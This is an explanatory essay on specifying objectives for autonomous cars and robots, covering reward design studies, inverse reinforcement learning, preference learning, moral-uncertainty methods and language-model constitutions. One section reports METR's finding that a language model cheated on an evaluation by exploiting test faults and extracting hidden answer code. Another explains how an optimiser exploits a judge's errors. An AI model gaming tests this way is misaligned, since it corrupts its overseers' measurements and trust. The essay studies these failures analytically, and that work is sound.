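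They also tried to detect bad controllers without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a controller's actions with those of a trusted one, usually a small network with decent results. They rated each detector by the chance that it gives a bad controller a higher alarm score than a good one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. Across 74 controllers, 38 of them bad, every detector did poorly on at least one task. One detector reached 88.9 per cent on a traffic task but only 45.2 per cent on the pandemic task.

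### Rewards tuned by trial and error

The seventh check of Knox and colleagues is only a warning, because adjusting a reward until a controller learns well may be harmless. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this practice is harmless. Of the 24 practitioners surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

They used a small game on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

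In the first experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings barely agreed, so a reward that did well under one setting did not reliably do well under the other. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward led to a total score of between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

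Changing the whole algorithm had similar effects. One reward produced an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this reward for its extreme difference, so the gap was likely to shrink on repetition. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference is still large, and it is a failure of training, since the reward came from a set of rewards whose optimal policies were correct in at least the easier layouts of the game.

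In the second experiment, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each person's reward almost exactly, so the results did not depend on how well training went. For 16 of the 30 rewards (53 per cent), that policy was wrong in at least one layout of the food and water. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in an easy layout. Of these, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

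One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, reasoning that this was the best state. The participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible by itself.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3), eats for about ten steps (10 × 1) and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1). The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water earns at least 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

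The participant had graded each state for how good it is, and 83 per cent of the group did the same at some point. A learner adds the grades up over time, so a mildly good state that is easy to stay in can earn more in total than an excellent one that takes time to reach. Only 30 per cent mentioned this. People can easily make the same mistake with an ethical principle, because they naturally judge situations one at a time. A well-meant reward for every moment in which a care robot's patient is calm may favour keeping the patient sedated.

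The study covers only one game, and most of its experts were students, including seven undergraduates. But the game was very simple, and almost all of the experts added shaping even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score. Engineers who design driving rewards have more experience and a much harder task.

Choosing weights by trial and error also changes what they mean. A weight of 100 on collisions can reflect a judgement about how bad a crash is relative to metres travelled, or just be the value at which one algorithm happened to learn well. In the second case, it is a mistake to read a moral judgement into the weight, and replacing the algorithm may change how the car treats pedestrians even if the reward stays the same.

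### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now carry out the trial and error of designing rewards. In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented Eureka, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 writes rewards as program code. Eureka trains simulated robots on several versions, then prompts GPT-4 to improve them using a summary of the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the 29 tasks tested.

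A system that uses a language model to write reward functions needs a separate measure of success to compare versions, and people have to supply it. If that measure is distance walked, a robot may score well by stamping across the floor in a way that would frighten anyone nearby. The language model might add a term to discourage this, since its training text includes much about what people dislike, but a search that selects rewards only by distance would not favor keeping the term. The designer still has to get the measure of success right, though it is at least shorter to state than the reward.

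Booth and colleagues' results suggest another weakness of automated reward search. These methods usually find a reward first, then hold it fixed while tuning everything else. If a reward works well only with the algorithm used to select it, searching for the reward and the algorithm together may give better results.

### Cheating in a 2026 evaluation

More capable systems still have this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model often exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task as instructed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with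 the same standard set-up.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. As in the boat race, the score was a proxy, here for the ability to do long pieces of work, and the model found ways to score well without it. METR could see this because its staff looked at how the model had obtained its results. The source of the fault is harder to establish than it was for the boat. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and its account does not trace the behaviour to the rewards OpenAI used in training.

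## Taking the objective from people instead of writing it

Designers who write a reward by hand can leave something out without noticing, as happened with the boat race and the highway merge. Most drivers pass cyclists tolerably well but couldn't write a formula for it. An engineer might therefore do better to collect evidence of what people want, such as how they drive or which of two outcomes they choose, and have a program infer the objective from it.

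### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, usually a person's, and looks for the reward behind it, whereas reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the formal problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off the different aims.

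In its basic form, the method has five steps:

1. Record what the person does in each state.
2. List the features that might matter to them, such as delay or distance from others.
3. Assume how they choose, for instance that they always take the best action.
4. Find weights on the features that make the recorded actions at least as good as every alternative.
5. Give the resulting reward to the controller.

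Suppose a driver can pass a cyclist with a gap of 0.8 m and no delay, 1.5 m and a delay of 4 seconds, or 2.5 m and a delay of 20 seconds. She chooses 1.5 m. If her reward is c times the gap minus t times the delay, then 1.5 m beats 0.8 m only if 0.7c ≥ 4t, and it beats 2.5 m only if c ≤ 16t. A metre of room is therefore worth between 5.7 and 16 seconds to her. If she makes the same choice on another road, where the widest gap delays her by 14 seconds, the upper limit falls to 10 seconds.

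More observations can narrow the range further, but c = t = 0 satisfies every inequality. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that all policies are optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. Engineers can exclude this answer by looking for the reward under which the person's choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But this method still relies on step 3. If the driver always took the worst action by her own standards, the same choices would show that she dislikes giving cyclists room.

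Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy good driving without choosing the weights. If a controller's average gap and average delay match the driver's, it earns the same reward as she does, whatever the weights c and t are. This guarantee covers only the listed features and holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of them. A controller that leaves 0.5 m on half its passes and 2.5 m on the rest has the same average gap as the driver, 1.5 m.

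### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about people's preferences without assuming that people choose well. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). To set practical obstacles aside, they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

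Take a driver who brakes for pedestrians except when low sun dazzles him. Four explanations fit his behaviour perfectly, but a car that served the inferred reward would behave very differently under each:

| What he wants | How he chooses | What the car does in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| To spare pedestrians | Well, except when dazzled | Brakes |
| To do exactly what he does in each state | Perfectly | Drives on |
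| To hit pedestrians | As badly as the first driver chooses well | Aims at them |
| Nothing | The same way whatever he wants | Anything |

In fact every possible reward fits, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. The usual remedy in science is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

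1. A planner and a reward together determine the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The second and fourth explanations add very little to a description of the behaviour. For the second, it is enough to write "1 for what he does, 0 for anything else" and "take the action with the highest reward". Both are therefore among the simplest explanations.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs, so the third explanation is about as simple as the first.

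These steps hold for any programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They can't prove the conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. But the third step is a problem even without the conjecture, because it means that choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

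Collecting more data doesn't help either, because the observer in the theorem already has all the data. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Assumptions that narrow the field

The further assumption can be modest. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation.

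One possible assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's value to the person and β, a positive number, measures how reliably they choose. If a driver choosing between two gaps takes the wider one nine times out of ten, its value to her exceeds the other's by (ln 9)/β, or about 2.2/β. This assumption rules out the zero reward, under which she would take each gap equally often, and the reversed reward, under which she would usually take the narrower one.

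The formula still gives the wrong result for a driver dazzled by the sun. Because he fails to brake whenever the sun is low, the formula implies that he cares less about pedestrians at sunset. It allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, and human biases are largely systematic.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to do better. Some researchers build in known biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Others try to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this and found significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues showed in experiments that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. An observer can also be wrong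 about a person's options. If the observer doesn't know that a hedge hides the road ahead, a driver who stays behind a cyclist may look as if he doesn't mind waiting.

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of human behaviour, so they study how much error in the model the inference can tolerate. That seems like the right question for engineers. The theorem shows that designers have to assume something about people, but they can defend "drivers generally don't want to hit pedestrians" much more easily than a weight of 10⁹.

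People can also correct a wrong inference if they know that a machine is learning from them. The dazzled driver, for example, could tell the car that he couldn't see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes an "assistance game" in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. The person may deliberately teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to accept being switched off, because the person's attempt to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

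### Inverse reward design

Writing a reward is also a kind of behaviour, so a robot can treat the formula as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w* for the weights the designer really wants, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃)

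Here φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour when it optimises w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w* given w̃. If two candidates for w* would have led to equally good behaviour in training, the written reward is no evidence for one over the other.

In their example, Alice designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and the robot later meets some. Because the training map contained no lava, her reward is just as likely whether she would hate lava, love it or not care. Suppose each square of dirt costs 1 point and the robot considers three possible values for a square of lava:

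| Value of a lava square | Detour over 10 squares of dirt | Shortcut over 4 of dirt and 2 of lava |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | −10 | −4 |
| −20 | −10 | −44 |
| +20 | −10 | +36 |
| Average | −10 | −4 |
| Worst case | −10 | −44 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut, as it would if it were certain of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

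Worst-case planning needs a common zero point. Subtracting 100 from both totals in the third row doesn't change which route is better under that reward, but it changes the worst cases to −110 for the detour and −64 for the shortcut. The robot then takes the shortcut and walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points and found that the average behaviour from training worked best.

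Their robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements per square. It had more trouble when the written reward used a classifier's labels (dirt, grass or target) instead of a weighted sum of the raw measurements, because it then had to find a weighted sum that matched behaviour planned on those labels. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated designers, and the method assumes that the right reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If no combination of features picks out lava, the robot can't be cautious about it.

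A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The numbers in the table would be the same for gold as for lava, so the robot would take the detour and lose 46 points. A car might similarly avoid crossing a newly painted cycle lane. When the starting state is the zero point, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. This is sensible on a lawn, but staying still on a motorway is dangerous.

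More evidence from the designer would reduce this drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking her follow-up questions will be essential. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them as evidence about a single true reward. But neither method guarantees that anyone will think of lava before the robot encounters it.

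### The Ethical Decision Head

Instead of watching people act, engineers can show them two outcomes and ask which is better. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this for crashes that braking can no longer prevent. Their component takes over from the rest of the driving system and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. It maximises

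R_total = 0.3·R_base + 0.7·R_learned + λ·R_explicit

R_base contains basic safety requirements, and R_learned comes from human judgements. R_explicit, which is normally switched off, either penalises casualties or subtracts 100 for swerving into pedestrians.

To learn from comparisons, Mbrice and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a neural network gives each outcome a score and

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

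Equal scores mean that raters are evenly split, and a 2-point lead for A means that they prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' answers.

The answers show which outcome raters prefer, but not by how much. If raters always prefer one death to two and one death to twenty, the data look the same for both comparisons. Mbrice and colleagues also rescale the learned scores and cap them at 3 standard deviations, so R_learned can add or subtract at most 2.1 points, however bad the outcome.

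The data consisted of 200 invented scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, each described by 40 numbers for features such as speed and the pedestrians in each direction. A codebook gave the action that minimises pedestrian casualties, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Two people without formal training in the ethical theories supplied the comparisons.

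After training with human feedback, the policy chose the casualty-minimising action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). A policy that always swerved left would be right in half of the 200 scenarios. Without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent during training, which isn't directly comparable with a final test result.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people and that the policy learned this faithfully. However, the policy swerved right but never left. A badly trained reward model would explain that, while a preference for self-sacrifice or inaction wouldn't obviously do so. In the caption to a plot of the rewards, the researchers blame overfitting to noise in the human preferences, but in their discussion they deny that the model failed. A test on new comparisons by the same raters would help settle this, because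 accuracy on the casualty labels doesn't measure how well the policy learned what the raters wanted.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from two raters reveals little about people in general. Their study better supports the design lesson that human feedback will move a car away from a goal an engineer could have written down, such as minimising casualties, wherever the raters disagree with it.

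### Supervision based on human reasons

Another approach keeps the ordinary controller and adds a monitor. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, start from the philosophical idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. Their monitor gives a continuous score between 0 and 1 for each of three parties:

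- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays in its lane and falls as it crosses the centre line.
- The driver's score starts to fall after 10 seconds within 12 m of a cyclist.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 m, and falls further if it stays that close for more than 5 seconds.

If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path and can temporarily lower the penalty for entering the opposite lane. In a simulation with the ordinary controller, the car stayed behind a slow cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the monitor, the driver's score fell below the threshold after 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

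The monitor raises an alarm but doesn't resolve the conflict, as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge. Its formulas also make the policymaker fairly lenient. The policymaker's score is exp(−0.2d) when the car is d metres over the line, so it doesn't fall to 0.7 until the car is about 1.8 m over. Engineers wrote these formulas and chose the thresholds partly from studies of drivers and cyclists. People therefore supplied evidence for the objective, but nobody asked the cyclist being overtaken whether she minded.

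*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, a companion paper by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), compares possible new paths by a weighted sum of the three scores. With equal weights, the path that passed closest to the cyclist ranked first, and following her ranked last. One reason may be that each score is an average over the whole trip. If a close pass lowers the cyclist's score from 1 to 0.3 for 2 seconds out of 20, her average is still 0.93.

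Small changes in the weights could switch the car to a different path, and Suryana and colleagues offer no principled way to set them. They multiply the total by a "balance" factor so that no party is ignored, but the factor depends only on the weights. It is the same for every path, so it can't change which path wins. (If one party has no weight at all, every path scores zero.)

### The Moral Machine and voting

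Two raters or three stakeholders can't represent a society. The largest attempt to ask the public is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes would kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

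The strength of these preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in the others. The respondents weren't a representative sample, since they chose to visit the site and many were young, educated men. The crashes were also artificial, because their outcomes were certain and the car knew the characters' ages and social status.

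Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from 1.3 million of these people in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). Their system works in four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person, with a weight on every feature of an outcome.
3. Average the weights into one model of society.
4. When a dilemma arises, use this model to predict how society would rank the options, and choose the winner of the resulting vote.

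The third step lets the car decide quickly without running a million models, but averaging can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two people each put a weight of +1 on sparing passengers rather than pedestrians, and a third puts −5 on it. The average is −1, so the car spares the pedestrians even though two of the three people would spare the passengers. In this kind of model, a large weight mostly reflects very consistent answers, so people who answer more consistently have more influence.

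Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out part of this approach in 2017. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) quotes the commission as forbidding "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". A car following this rule is therefore not allowed to use the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the survey. The rule limits which variables may enter the controller's objective, whatever weight the public would give them.

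### Moral uncertainty

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman looked for compromises between moral theories instead of between voters. In *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the designer gives each theory a credence, which is the probability that it is right. The obvious method is to add up the theories' values for each action, weighted by credence. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a controller diverts it towards one person, and that the designer gives a utilitarian theory a credence of 0.4 and a theory against causing death 0.6:

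| | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −5 |
| Value under the ban, if a violation counts as 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | −1 | −2 |
| Weighted total, if a violation counts as 10 | −6.4 | −2 |

The controller diverts the trolley if violating the ban counts as 1 and does nothing if it counts as 10, but the ban doesn't determine which number to use. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore have the theories vote. In one version, each theory gets votes in proportion to its credence and learns where to use them. In another, the controller rescales each theory's values so that their typical spread is the same. A theory then has more influence in situations where its values for the available actions differ more than usual.

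They tested these methods on simple grid-world versions of the trolley problem and found drawbacks in each. With a fixed budget, for instance, raising the stakes for one theory may not change the result. Voting removes the arbitrary units, but the designer must still choose the credences and write each theory as a set of numbers.

### Common preferences and justified principles

Evans and colleagues describe a tension between what the public accepts and what morality requires. If people reject automated cars, nobody gets the safety benefits, which is a reason to respect common moral attitudes. But data on human behaviour contain prejudice and selfishness, which a controller that learns from the data will reproduce.

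Public attitudes can also conflict. In a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of cars that minimise casualties but were reluctant to ride in one that might sacrifice them. An objective based on a survey about other people's cars would therefore differ from one based on what buyers choose. Somebody has to decide which is better evidence of what people want and justify that choice.

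A common preference is a good guide when the people who hold it also bear the consequences. If most cyclists want a gap of 1.5 m, that is a strong reason to leave 1.5 m. A common preference is a much weaker guide to who should bear a risk, because the majority can shift the risk onto others. Moral Machine respondents tended to spare people of higher social status, and it is hard to think of a reason for this that a homeless person should accept.

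Evans and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Their method gives every road user a claim on the car, and the strength of each claim depends on how badly that person could be hurt. The designers choose the principle for weighing the claims. Surveys can inform that choice by showing which principles people will accept, but the designers also have to justify it to the people whose claims are outweighed.

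### Robot constitutions

Language models let designers leave a principle in ordinary language. A robot proposes an action, and a model judges whether it complies with a written list of rules, called a constitution. Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They have models generate rules from examples of undesirable situations, rather than writing a few abstract laws like Asimov's. A process called auto-amending then revises the rules, partly by having a model imagine cases in which a rule would give the wrong answer. The revisions tend to make the rules more general.

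They also built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of questions about which actions are acceptable, based partly on images and hospital reports of injuries. With a generated constitution, agreement with human judgements reached 84.3 per cent at best, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, adds videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, to test whether models detect the danger in time to intervene.

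An agreement rate of 84.3 per cent would mean many false alarms in everyday use. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them unacceptable, and the judge is wrong about 15.7 per cent of both the acceptable and the unacceptable ones. It would stop 84 unacceptable actions and let 16 through, but it would also stop about 1,550 harmless ones. Most everyday actions are probably easier to judge than the benchmark's questions, so the real error rate could be much lower.

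A language judge makes part of the translation easier because the designer no longer needs a variable for everything that matters. A rule against frightening people can work without a formula for fear, and the judge can consider a promise or a refusal if it appears in the description of the scene. Members of the public can also read a constitution and object to it, which few of them could do with a cost function.

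However, the meaning of "frightening" now depends on the model's training. Two models can apply the same sentence differently, so replacing the judge can change the robot's principles even if the constitution stays the same. Raising the score on a benchmark doesn't remove this dependence, because the benchmark contains particular people's answers to particular questions.

The robot also needs numbers to move. If it is told to "hand her the cup gently", a lower-level controller has to choose a speed and a grip force, and the designer still has to set the weights for that choice. A judge that gives probabilities needs a threshold, just as a pedestrian classifier does.

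A robot that searches for an approved plan will also find the judge's mistakes, just as other optimisers exploit errors in a learned reward. If the judge wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad plans and its errors are independent, a robot that submits 100 bad plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. A designer can limit the number of attempts or send doubtful cases to a person, but can't check the judge's definition of harm by reading the constitution.
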